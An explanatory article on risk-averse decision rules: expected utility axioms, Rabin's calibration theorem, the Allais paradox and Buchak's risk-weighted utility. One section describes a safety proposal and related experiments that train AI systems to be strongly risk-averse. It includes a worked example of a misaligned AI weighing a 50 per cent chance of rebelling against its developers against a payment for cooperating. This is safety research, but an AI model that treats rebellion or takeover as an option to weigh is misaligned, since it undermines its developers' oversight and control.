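# Risk-averse decision rules that do not maximise expected utility, and whether they can be coherent

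## What does it mean to rank lotteries by more than their average?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when the results are uncertain. Its standard rule, maximising expected utility, is to give each possible result a number for how good it is, average those numbers with the probabilities as weights, and take the option with the highest average. Economists and philosophers have relied on this rule since the middle of the twentieth century, but some have always argued that an agent may reasonably care about the shape of the whole distribution, for instance how bad the worst tenth of cases is, or how likely ruin is. Such an agent might be an investor who seeks the highest average return but refuses any plan with more than a 1 per cent chance of bankruptcy. People have long disputed whether anyone can follow a rule like this investor's without some kind of inconsistency, and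 much of the dispute depends on what "average" and "inconsistency" mean.

In this theory, agents choose between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose the only outcomes are $0, $50 and $100, and an agent must choose between a safe lottery and a risky one. The safe lottery pays $50 for certain. The risky lottery pays $0 with probability 0.2, $50 with probability 0.5 and $100 with probability 0.3. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. This agent's utilities are 0 for $0, 0.7 for $50 and 1 for $100, so the expected utility of the risky lottery is 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65.

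An agent can also face a mixture of lotteries, such as a fair coin toss that leads to the safe lottery on heads and the risky one on tails. Decision theorists treat this two-stage arrangement as a single lottery, with the probabilities multiplied out.

| Lottery | Chance of $0 | Chance of $50 | Chance of $100 | Mean money | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 | 0 | $50 | 0.70 |
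| Risky | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | $55 | 0.65 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.15 | $52.50 | 0.675 |

On either kind of mean, the mixture is exactly halfway between the two lotteries it combines. An agent who maximises mean money but accepts at most a 10 per cent chance of ending with nothing chooses the safe lottery over the risky one. But the same agent chooses the mixture over the safe lottery, because the mixture has a higher mean and its chance of $0 is just within the limit. So the agent rejects the risky lottery but accepts a coin toss that may lead to it, which no one who ranks lotteries by an average, of money or of anything else, would do.

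### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that the theory can begin with preferences between lotteries instead of a utility function. They looked for conditions under which those preferences amount to maximising an average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes their conditions as the first and historically most important set of axioms for lotteries with known probabilities.

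Write A ≽ B when the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B when the agent strictly prefers A, and A ~ B when the agent is indifferent. Write αA + (1 − α)C for the mixture that yields lottery A with probability α and lottery C otherwise. The axioms are:

- Completeness. The agent can compare any two lotteries: for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity. If A ≻ B ≻ C, then some mixtures of A and C are better than B and some are worse: there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αA + (1 − α)C ≻ B ≻ βA + (1 − β)C.
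- Independence. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was: for all A, B and C and every α above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if αA + (1 − α)C ≽ αB + (1 − α)C.

Continuity implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth taking. Many people balk at this when the bad outcome is death and the reward is $10. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* repeats, is that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite the small chance of being killed. An agent who gave absolute priority to avoiding disaster would never cross the road for the money.

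The usual argument for independence involves a coin toss. In the version in Machina's *Choice Under Uncertainty* (1990), an agent must say before the toss whether it would rather have A or B on heads, knowing that tails brings C either way. The answer matters only if the coin lands heads, and then the agent faces a plain choice between A and B, so it seems only rational to answer as it would have without the coin. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* accordingly treats independence as an axiom of dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent later carries out the plan it ranked best at the start. The argument has force, but it assumes that what would have happened on tails has no bearing on what to want on heads. Someone who cares about the overall chance of ruin rejects that assumption, because they think the amount of risk it is reasonable to take on heads depends on how much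 risk tails already contains.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B), where EU(A) is the sum of p(x)u(x) over the outcomes x of A. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, which are also what differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

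With finitely many outcomes, the proof is short. Mixtures of the best and worst outcomes get steadily better as the weight on the best rises, and by continuity some weight makes the mixture exactly as good as a given lottery A. We call that weight U(A). The 0.7 in the example means that the agent is indifferent between $50 for certain and a 70 per cent chance of $100 with nothing otherwise. If we mix A and B in the proportions α and 1 − α, independence lets us replace each lottery with its equivalent mixture of best and worst without changing how good the whole is. The result is a mixture of best and worst in which the best has weight αU(A) + (1 − α)U(B). The utility of a mixture is therefore the average of the utilities of its parts, and since every lottery is a mixture of its outcomes, the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes.

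### Straight lines in a triangle

A diagram that HET Website's *The Early Debates* credits to the economist Jacob Marschak (1950) shows the role of independence. The horizontal axis gives the probability of the worst of three outcomes, and the vertical axis gives the probability of the best. The middle outcome has the remaining probability. Every lottery over the three outcomes is then a point in a right-angled triangle. The safe lottery is at the corner (0, 0), the risky one is at (0.2, 0.3), and their mixture is halfway along the line between them. An indifference curve joins lotteries that the agent likes equally.

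Independence implies that these curves are straight. Suppose P ~ Q, and we mix each of them with Q in the same proportion. Mixing Q with itself gives Q, while mixing P with Q gives a point on the segment between them. By independence the agent is indifferent between the two results. This holds for any proportion, so the whole segment belongs to one indifference curve. The curves must also be parallel. If we mix P and Q, in the same proportion, with the certainty of $0, both points move towards that corner by the same fraction of their distance from it. The segment joining them gets shorter but keeps its direction, and by independence the agent is still indifferent between its ends.

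EconPort gives the slope of the lines as [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] / [u(x₃) − u(x₂)], with the outcomes numbered from worst to best. For the agent in the example this is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Each extra percentage point of risk of getting $0 must therefore be offset by about 2.3 extra points of chance of $100, with both increases taken from the probability of the middle outcome. An agent who maximised mean money would need only one point. The ratio is the same everywhere in the triangle, whether the lottery already carries a 1 per cent chance of $0 or a 60 per cent chance. Decision theorists call this linearity in the probabilities, and Machina notes that it is equivalent to independence. It also means that the slope of a single line is enough to determine the agent's preferences over the entire triangle. Bauch (2024), in *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity*, used this geometry to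 show that, for an agent with three possible outcomes and a complete, transitive ranking that obeys independence, continuity need not be assumed if the agent is indifferent between some two distinct lotteries.

Under a rule that focuses on the worst outcomes, the agent does not trade a higher chance of a bad outcome for a higher chance of a good one at a constant rate. With the 10 per cent limit described above, the agent accepts one extra percentage point of chance of $0 for each extra percentage point of chance of $100, until the chance of $0 reaches 10 per cent. Above that, no extra chance of $100 is enough.

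### The mean of what?

In the table, the risky lottery has the higher mean payoff but the safe one has the higher mean utility, and this disagreement does not depend on limits or tails. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat valued gambles by their mean payoff, but the St. Petersburg game soon exposed a problem with this method. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $1 if that takes one toss, $2 if it takes two, $4 if it takes three, and so on. The mean payoff is infinite, yet few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently proposed that people average the utility of money, which grows more slowly than money. Machina calculates that the game is worth about $9 to someone with a logarithmic utility function and $50,000 in the bank.

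An agent who refuses a gamble with a higher mean in money may still be maximising the mean of another quantity, such as utility. A risk-averse person prefers the less spread-out of two lotteries with the same mean, so we learn little from calling someone risk-averse until we specify which quantity is being averaged.

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, illustrates this with two people who would both rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would value the second $50 as much as the first, but he prefers a guarantee of $50 to a gamble that might leave him with nothing. Expected utility theory explains both preferences in the same way, with a utility function that flattens as money increases. This explanation fits Alice, but whether it misdescribes Bob depends on whether there is any fact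 about how much he values money apart from what he prefers.

Realists about utility think it measures something that exists independently of the agent's preferences between lotteries, such as strength of desire, and that preferences are evidence of it. Constructivists think preferences define utility as whatever quantity the agent's choices maximise the average of. The two positions are slightly closer than they sound because, as Buchak points out in *Decision Theory*, whether preferences define utility and whether utility is psychologically real are separate questions. A functionalist, for example, can hold that utility is a real mental quantity defined partly by its role in producing preferences.

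The choice between these views matters for anyone who wants to depart from mean utility. If utilities come from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, there is nothing to depart from, because an agent who satisfies the axioms maximises mean utility by construction, and one who violates them has no utility function of that kind. A rule such as "maximise mean utility, but keep the chance of disaster below a limit" therefore needs a scale of goodness from somewhere else. A ranking of outcomes from worst to best may be enough for the limit, which only requires separating disasters from everything else, but it is not enough for the mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory gives an example in which a fair coin toss between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and a toss between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. If the numbers record only an order, the 5 can be relabelled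 as a 10, which raises the second average to 5 and reverses the comparison.

Realists already have their scale. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, observes that on what he calls the substantive interpretation, the strength of a person's preferences could be measurable even where some of the axioms fail. But realism also limits what the theorem can establish. Buchak distinguishes two readings of "maximise expected utility". It can mean "given your utility function, maximise its average" or "be such that there is some utility function whose average you maximise", and only the second is equivalent to the axioms. Bob could satisfy all four axioms by ranking lotteries by the average of a curved function of what he really values. He would then be risk-averse about value itself, and no theorem about lotteries would show that he was doing anything wrong.

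Constructivists can also build the utility scale from weaker axioms, as Buchak does by comparing tradeoffs. Suppose that, for some agent, getting $10 instead of $0 on heads exactly makes up for getting $150 instead of $170 on tails, and that getting $110 instead of $100 on heads does too. Then the two $10 steps are worth the same to that agent. Expected-utility theorists require this equality to hold in every gamble. Buchak requires it only among gambles that put the events in the same order from worst to best, since an agent may care more about a $10 improvement when it raises the minimum. With her other axioms, this still yields a utility scale that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, for an agent who does not maximise its mean. Where the quantity at stake is money, lives or years of life, one can skip the construction and apply the rule to that quantity directly, but this treats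 every unit of it as equally valuable.

### Three things "coherent" can mean

Stochastic dominance compares lotteries without using a scale. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Shifting a tenth of the probability in the risky lottery from $0 to $100 makes the chances 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The chance of at least $50 rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the chance of $100 from 0.3 to 0.4, so the new lottery dominates the old. In the triangle, any move up or to the left produces a lottery that dominates the one it started from. Neither of the original safe and risky lotteries dominates the other, because the safe one gives a better chance of at least $50 and the risky one gives a better chance of $100.

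In the least demanding sense, an agent is coherent if it has a consistent ranking of lotteries that respects dominance. Any formula that assigns a number to each distribution, such as its median payoff or the chance of getting at least $40, produces a complete and transitive ranking, because numbers are themselves ordered that way. Conversely, for a finite set of options, a utility function can represent any complete and transitive ranking. Dominance rules out some formulas, such as the mean minus twice the standard deviation, a measure of spread. This formula gives a 10 per cent chance of $100, with nothing otherwise, a score of 10 − 60 = −50, which ranks it below a certain $0 even though it never pays less than $0. Many other rules respect dominance, including Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which weights each improvement in utility by a function of the probability of getting at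 least that much, provided that this function always increases.

"Coherent" can also mean that the agent satisfies the expected-utility axioms, but even defenders of the axioms do not treat them all as matters of coherence. Wedgwood puts completeness among the "structure axioms", which concern how rich a set of preferences the agent has, and reserves "coherence" for others, including transitivity and independence. Of these, independence is the contested one. Many people violate it when choosing between the pairs of lotteries that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, though they can still have a complete and transitive ranking. Theorists often compare the axioms to logic, which tests whether beliefs are consistent with each other, not whether they are true. Buchak accepts much of the comparison, but she points out that weaker sets of axioms also yield well-behaved utilities and probabilities,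 for agents who maximise something other than the average. If she is right, theorists need an argument for calling independence a requirement of consistency.

The usual argument relies on another sense of "coherent", in which an agent is coherent if its preferences never lead it, over a series of choices, into a loss it could have avoided. The standard example of such a loss is a money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. *Why MEU?*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, presents this as an attractive reason to accept the axioms, since almost any preferences that violate them can support choosing a plan that is worse than another available plan however things turn out. The chapter also maintains that a desire for predictability is not incoherent. A defender of a tail-sensitive rule can therefore admit that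 it violates independence but deny that it leads to needless loss, and the critic then has to produce a series of choices in which it does.

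## How much aversion to risk can expected utility express?

An expected-utility maximiser can be very cautious about money if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, which makes its utility function concave. For example, if an agent's utility for a total of x dollars is √x, a fair coin toss between $0 and $100 has an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, the same as the utility of $25. The agent would therefore accept any certain sum above $25 in place of the gamble, even though the gamble's mean is $50. Economists call the certain $25 the gamble's certainty equivalent, and the $25 difference between that and the mean the risk premium.

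For any concave utility function u, the expected utility of a coin toss is the height of the midpoint of a straight line between two points on the graph, and the utility of the mean is the height of the graph directly above that midpoint. Jensen's inequality extends this to all gambles. If u is concave, no gamble has a higher expected utility than receiving its mean for certain. The converse also holds, as Buchak notes, so under expected utility theory aversion to risk in money is equivalent to diminishing marginal utility of money.

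It is easy to compare the risk of a gamble with that of its mean, which has no spread. To compare other pairs, the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz defined a mean-preserving spread in 1970. It moves probability from an outcome to higher and lower outcomes, in proportions that keep the mean the same. For example, an even chance of $40 or $60 has a mean of $50. Replacing the $60 with a coin toss between $40 and $80 gives a lottery that pays $40 with probability 0.75 and $80 with probability 0.25, and its mean is still $50. The square-root agent's expected utility falls from 7.04 to 6.98. No agent with a concave utility function would prefer the new lottery, because the change replaces $60 with a gamble whose mean is $60. Rothschild and Stiglitz also proved a converse: if two lotteries have the same mean and every agent with a concave utility function likes the first at least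 as much, then a series of mean-preserving spreads, possibly infinite, leads from the first to the second.

A higher standard deviation is not enough to make one lottery a spread of another. A lottery that pays $50 with probability 0.9, and nothing otherwise, has a mean of $45 and a standard deviation of $15. A second lottery, which pays $35 with probability 0.75 and $75 with probability 0.25, has the same mean and a standard deviation of about $17. The square-root agent still prefers the second, since it never pays less than $35. Someone who values every dollar equally up to $50, and has no use for more, prefers the first. Both agents are risk-averse about money, but they disagree about which lottery is riskier.

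Expected utility can express a good deal of concern about bad tails if the utility function is steep enough over the worst outcomes. But it does not allow the importance of a bad outcome to depend on what else is in the lottery.

### The same choice for different reasons

Buchak's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who like coffee. One cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys each of the first several cups equally, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very valuable upside. Both would rather have one cup than toss a coin for two cups or none. As with Alice and Bob and their $50, a concave utility function fits both drinkers' choices but captures only the first drinker's reasons for choosing that way.

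This need not trouble constructivists, who only ask the function to fit the preferences. Buchak answers that a mistaken account of someone's reasons will eventually attribute preferences to them that they do not have. Suppose we offer each drinker either a 2 per cent chance of one cup or a 1 per cent chance of two. By independence, anyone who preferred the certain cup to the coin toss must prefer the 2 per cent chance of one cup. The person who cannot drink a second cup will have that preference. The other chose the certain cup because it was guaranteed, and now neither option guarantees anything, so she may well prefer the chance of two cups. If she does, no utility function for coffee fits both of her choices.

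### Small stakes and large stakes

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that using a concave utility function to explain caution over modest sums can imply extreme caution over larger ones. For example, suppose an expected-utility maximiser with a concave utility function would reject an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. That agent must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

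The proof compares the utility of successive blocks of dollars. Let w be the agent's present wealth, and let r be the utility of the last $100 of it, u(w) − u(w − 100). Since the agent rejects the bet, the next $110 is worth at most r. The agent would also reject the bet at a wealth of w + 110, so the second $110 is worth at most as much as the $100 just below it. That $100 is the upper part of the first $110, where by concavity each dollar is worth least, so it has at most 10/11 of the utility of that block. In the same way, every further $110 is worth at most 10/11 of the $110 before it. The series r(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) sums to 11r, so no gain, however large, can add more than 11r.

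The first $100 below w is worth r, and by concavity the second is worth at least r. At a wealth of w − 200 the agent would still reject the bet, so the third $100 is worth at least as much as the $110 that begins at w − 200. That $110 is worth at least as much per dollar as the first $100, so the third $100 is worth at least 1.1r. The factor of 1.1 applies again every $200. A loss of $1,000 therefore lowers utility by at least 2r(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴), or about 12.2r, which outweighs an equally likely gain of 11r.

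Gelman (2005) points out that the strong assumption here is that the agent refuses the small bet over a wide range of wealth. The refusal need not hold at every level of wealth, though. In another of Rabin's results, an agent refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever its lifetime wealth is below $350,000. With $340,000, this agent must also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

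Some economists reply that the theorem concerns the wrong utility function. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, summarises an argument by James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj that the problem arises for the utility of wealth but not for the utility of income. A function defined on gains and losses can have a kink at the status quo, which makes the agent dislike small bets at any level of wealth without requiring the curve to keep bending at the same rate. But the agent may then rank the same two distributions of final wealth differently, depending on what it takes as its starting point.

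People do seem to choose this way. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017), in *Resolving Rabin's Paradox*, distinguish two offers. In one, a person comes to regard some extra sum as their own, then considers an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11. In the other, the person chooses between that sum and an even chance of getting €10 less or €11 more than it. Final wealth is the same in both, so anyone who cares only about final wealth must treat them alike. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the shift in starting point explains Rabin's pattern, and that neither the curvature of utility nor the weighting of probabilities contributes to it.

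Even so, weighting probabilities would be enough in theory. If an agent values every dollar equally but gives the better side of a coin toss a weight below 10/21, or about 0.476, it will refuse to risk $10 to win $11. With a weight of 0.47, the same agent would risk $100 on a coin toss to win anything above about $113, which is not absurd. But abandoning expected utility does not automatically solve the problem, because *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal 2008) shows that arguments like Rabin's also apply to a broad range of its rivals.

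Rabin's theorem is better evidence about how people choose than about how they should choose. A defender of expected utility as a standard of rationality can say that an agent ought to be nearly risk-neutral about a coin toss for $100, and that people who turn down the bet are making a mistake. That position is consistent, but it means giving up concave utility of wealth as an explanation of everyday caution.

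### Extreme caution as a design goal

Expected utility can easily express the opposite combination, near-neutrality at small stakes and extreme caution at large ones. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion makes the same choices between gambles at every level of wealth, and its utility has an upper bound. Rabin cites an example from Bengt Hansson (1988) in which such an agent is indifferent between $7 and a coin toss that pays $21 or nothing. This agent must prefer the $7 to any gamble with less than roughly a 40 per cent chance of winning, however large the prize.

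Rabin and Hansson treat this extreme risk aversion as an absurdity, but the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill want to use it as a safeguard. Their paper for Forethought, *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), proposes training AI systems to have a utility of roughly 1 − e^(−0.01w) for resources worth w dollars. Unlimited resources then have a utility of at most 1. If a system with goals its developers did not intend thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, and would get nothing if it failed, rebelling is worth at most 0.5 to it. If it is also 51 per cent confident that its developers would keep a promise to pay it for cooperating, an offer of $394 is enough to make cooperating better. A system that maximised its mean resources would require more than half the universe. If the constant in the utility function were 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the system would be almost neutral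 about a coin toss for $2,001, and the necessary offer would be about $3.94 million.

The proposal satisfies the axioms because the system maximises expected utility. Thornley and MacAskill count this as an advantage over rules that weight outcomes by their rank, since the usual money pumps do not work against the system. They admit that it seems unwise to prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe, but they doubt that the system would change this preference on reflection. A more practical worry is that developers can train the system only on small gambles, and its caution would have to carry over to enormous ones.

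*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The model was trained on choices with prizes of up to $100 and then given hypothetical choices with stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude higher. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a question from the middle of the range, in which the model has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between two gambles. The first gives an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 and the second a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000. In either case, the model otherwise loses the $70,000. The mean of the second gamble is higher by more than $660,000, but the target function is so steep over losses of this size that the choice depends almost entirely on the chance of losing, which is 14 per cent for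 the first gamble and 22 per cent for the second.

At the highest stakes, the untrained model chose the safe option about 2 per cent of the time. It did so around 70 per cent of the time after training on 1,000 worked answers, and 52 per cent after training on 600 pairs of better and worse answers. Adjusting the model's activations as it ran, without further training, gave 39 per cent. Zhang and colleagues do not consider any of these results consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. Dhoot and colleagues instead trained four models to adopt a character whose written description includes the utility function. When they changed the format of the questions, their two Qwen models averaged 90 and 95 per cent, against 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on the original format. On two Gemma models, however, the older methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on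 every question close to the point of indifference, which suggests that it had learned general caution rather than the utility function.

Current frontier models are only mildly risk-averse without such training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have a risk premium of about 5 per cent for gambles with a mean of $10 and about 15 per cent for gambles with a mean of $10 million. By contrast, an agent with constant absolute risk aversion and a 5 per cent premium on a coin toss for $20 would value a coin toss for $20 million at about $69.

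### The Allais choices

Rabin's argument relies on concavity and on a preference that holds across many levels of wealth. Maurice Allais's example requires neither, because it involves a pair of preferences that no utility function of any shape can fit. In Buchak's version, an agent chooses between L1 and L2, and then between L3 and L4.

| Lottery | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
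|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| L2 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| L3 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| L4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Most people prefer L1 to L2, because the chances of winning are nearly the same and the prize is much larger. Most also prefer L4 to L3, because L4 guarantees $1 million and L3 might leave them with nothing. We can set the utility of $0 at zero and write u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. If the agent maximises expected utility, the first preference means that 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁. The second means that u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅. Subtracting 0.89u₁ from both sides gives 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅, which contradicts the first inequality.

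The Allais preferences violate the independence axiom. Let A be $1 million for certain, and let B be a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. L4 gives an 11 per cent chance of A, and L3 gives an 11 per cent chance of B, with $1 million in the remaining 89 per cent. L2 and L1 give the same chances of A and B respectively, but with $0 in the remaining 89 per cent. Independence requires the agent to rank A and B the same way whatever the other 89 per cent contains. Someone with the Allais preferences reverses the ranking between the two pairs, although neither preference violates stochastic dominance.

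In the triangle of lotteries, the lines from L4 to L3 and from L2 to L1 both have a slope of 10, because each trade adds one percentage point to the chance of winning nothing and ten to the chance of winning $5 million. An expected-utility maximiser, whose indifference lines are parallel, would accept both trades or neither. Someone with the Allais preferences rejects the trade that adds the first percentage point of risk but accepts the one that adds the ninetieth. Defenders of expected utility can call this reversal a mistake, or say that winning nothing is a worse outcome for someone who has passed up a certain million. Buchak and others instead give up independence and let the agent put more weight on the worse outcomes.

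## How do rules that give bad outcomes extra weight work?

We can calculate an expected utility from the bottom up. We start with the utility of the worst outcome, because the agent is certain to get at least that. Then we add the improvement in utility from the worst outcome to the next worst, multiplied by the probability of getting at least the next worst, and so on up to the best outcome. One of Buchak's examples is a lottery that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. If utility equals money, the total is 1 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 2, which is also the ordinary average.

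Risk-weighted expected utility changes only the multipliers. In place of each probability p it uses r(p), where r is the agent's risk function. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ in order from worst to best, the formula is

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The function r has r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never decreases. Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p², which makes the lottery above worth 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = 1.375.

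The same risk function makes an agent cautious about utility itself. An even chance of 0 or 2 units of utility has a mean of 1, but its risk-weighted value is 0 + (½)² × 2 = 0.5, so the agent prefers any guaranteed amount above 0.5 to the gamble.

The economist John Quiggin proposed a formula of this kind in 1982 and called it anticipated utility. Economists now call such rules rank-dependent. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, gives the formula as a sum of weighted utilities, w₁u(x₁) + … + wₙu(xₙ). The weight wᵢ is r(Pᵢ) − r(Pᵢ₊₁), except that the best outcome has weight r(Pₙ). This is the formula above with the terms regrouped. In the three-prize lottery, the weights are 0.75 for $1, 0.1875 for $2 and 0.0625 for $4. The $2 and $4 prizes are equally likely, but $2 gets three times the weight because it ranks lower. Quiggin took the probabilities as given, while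 Buchak uses the agent's own degrees of belief. Menahem Yaari's 1987 version makes utility equal to money, so all of the agent's risk aversion comes from r.

A risk function that curves upwards, like p², gives extra weight to worse outcomes. If r(p) = p, the agent maximises expected utility. At one extreme, r is 0 for every probability below 1, and the agent considers only the worst possible outcome. The agent's utility function can be curved too. Starmer notes that even someone whose utility for money rises ever more steeply can be averse to risk in money, if r gives enough extra weight to worse outcomes.

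We can in principle measure r from choices. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth 2019) gives the example of someone who values every cent equally but will pay at most 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. An observer who treats betting odds as beliefs will wrongly conclude that this person thinks heads has a 10 per cent chance. The observer can avoid this by first asking whether the person minds which side of the coin wins the prize. If not, the person must consider heads and tails equally likely, whatever their attitude to risk, and the price of 10 cents then shows that r(½) = 0.1.

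### The Allais lotteries again

With utilities of 0 for $0, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, the p² rule produces the usual Allais preferences, which expected utility maximisation cannot produce with any utility function.

| Lottery | Calculation | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |
| L2 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| L3 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| L4 | 1 | 1 |

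The agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. Raising the chance of winning something from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.0199 to r, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.11 adds only 0.0021, so an extra percentage point counts over nine times as much when it makes winning certain. Any utility for $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99 gives the same preferences.

In the triangle of lotteries, this agent's indifference curves are arcs of circles. If p₁ is the chance of $0 and p₃ the chance of $5 million, the value of a lottery is (1 − p₁)² + p₃², the square of its distance from the corner where $0 is certain. A straight line between two points on an arc passes closer to that corner than the arc does, so the agent values a mixture of the two lotteries less than either one. For example, it values a sure utility of 1 and a 71 per cent chance of utility 2 equally, at 1, but values a coin toss between them at only 0.85. This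 violates betweenness, the condition that a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them.

### What replaces independence

Rank-dependent rules keep a restricted form of independence called comonotonic independence. Two lotteries are comonotonic if events have the same order from worst to best in both. Under full independence, if two lotteries share an outcome, we can replace it in both with any other outcome without changing the agent's preference. Starmer explains that comonotonic independence guarantees this only when the replacement doesn't change the order of the outcomes. For example, if both lotteries have a 5 per cent chance of the same top prize, making that prize larger in both must not change the preference.

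The Allais preferences do not violate the restricted axiom, as a draw from 100 numbered tickets shows. L4 pays $1 million on every ticket. L3 pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and $1 million on the rest. Changing the $1 million on tickets 12 to 100 to $0 turns L4 into L2 and L3 into L1. Ticket 1 is the worst ticket in L3 but among the best in L2. Because the change alters the order of the tickets, the axiom does not require the preference between L4 and L3 to carry over to L2 and L1.

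Buchak's representation theorem starts from preferences between acts whose probabilities are not given, and it restricts the comparison of tradeoffs in the same way. It also needs an axiom called Strong Comparative Probability, which requires the agent to have a stable ranking of events by likelihood, shown by the event on which the agent would rather place the better of two prizes. Without this axiom, an agent might care more about an event that brings the worst outcome because the agent thinks bad events are more likely. An agent who satisfies all the axioms has exactly one probability function, one risk function r and one utility function, apart from the choice of the utility function's zero and unit. The theorem can therefore separate caution due to the diminishing value of money from caution due to r.

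### Weighting as a choice of means

Buchak regards decision theory as a precise account of how to choose means to ends. The utility function measures how much the agent wants each outcome, and the probability function measures how likely each act is to bring about that outcome. Buchak argues that these do not settle whether to choose an act that guarantees something fairly good or one that offers a chance of something much better, because the agent must also decide how to pursue its aims as a whole. Two people may want money equally and agree on every probability, yet one may think that a likely moderate sum serves the aim of getting money better than an unlikely large one.

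Under expected utility theory, everyone has the same risk function, r(p) = p. Buchak sees no more reason for rationality to require everyone to have the same risk function than to require everyone to have the same desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares choosing r to a problem of distributive justice among the people the agent might turn out to be, where r determines how much the interests of the luckiest count.

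This is a good answer to the charge that such an agent must be confused about its values or the probabilities, but a less successful defence of every risk function the formula allows. An agent who looks only at the worst outcome would take a certain $1 over a 99.9999 per cent chance of $1 million, which hardly seems an effective way to pursue money. A defender of expected utility can also question the comparison with justice. The badly off in a society actually live with their small shares, whereas only one of an agent's possible futures will happen, and each one's probability already measures how seriously to take it. Buchak concludes that, now that we can see what these agents are doing, their critics have to explain what is irrational about it.

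### Extra weight by other routes

In rank-dependent rules, an outcome's weight depends on its position among the others, whereas in Soo Hong Chew and Kenneth MacCrimmon's weighted utility theory of 1979, it depends on the outcome itself. Each outcome x has a probability p(x), a utility u(x) and a positive weight g(x), and a lottery's value is the sum of p(x)g(x)u(x) divided by the sum of p(x)g(x). Suppose the utilities are again 0, 1 and 2, and $0 has a weight of 11 while the other prizes have a weight of 1. L1 is then worth 0.02, L2 0.011, L3 0.991 and L4 1, so this agent also has the Allais preferences.

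The agent's indifference curves are straight lines that would all meet at a point outside the triangle, so the rule satisfies betweenness. Starmer doubts that the theory's weakened independence axiom has much intuitive appeal, and suspects that theorists assume it because it leads to a simple function that fits the evidence. That may be reason enough to assume the axiom for predicting choices, but it does not help to show that the choices are rational.

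Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion (1991) also satisfies betweenness. It gives extra weight to outcomes worse than the lottery's certainty equivalent. If these outcomes count three times as much as the others, an even chance of 0 or 2 is worth 0.5, as it is under the p² rule. An earlier theory by David Bell, and by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, compares each outcome with what the agent had expected and adjusts the outcome's utility for disappointment or elation.

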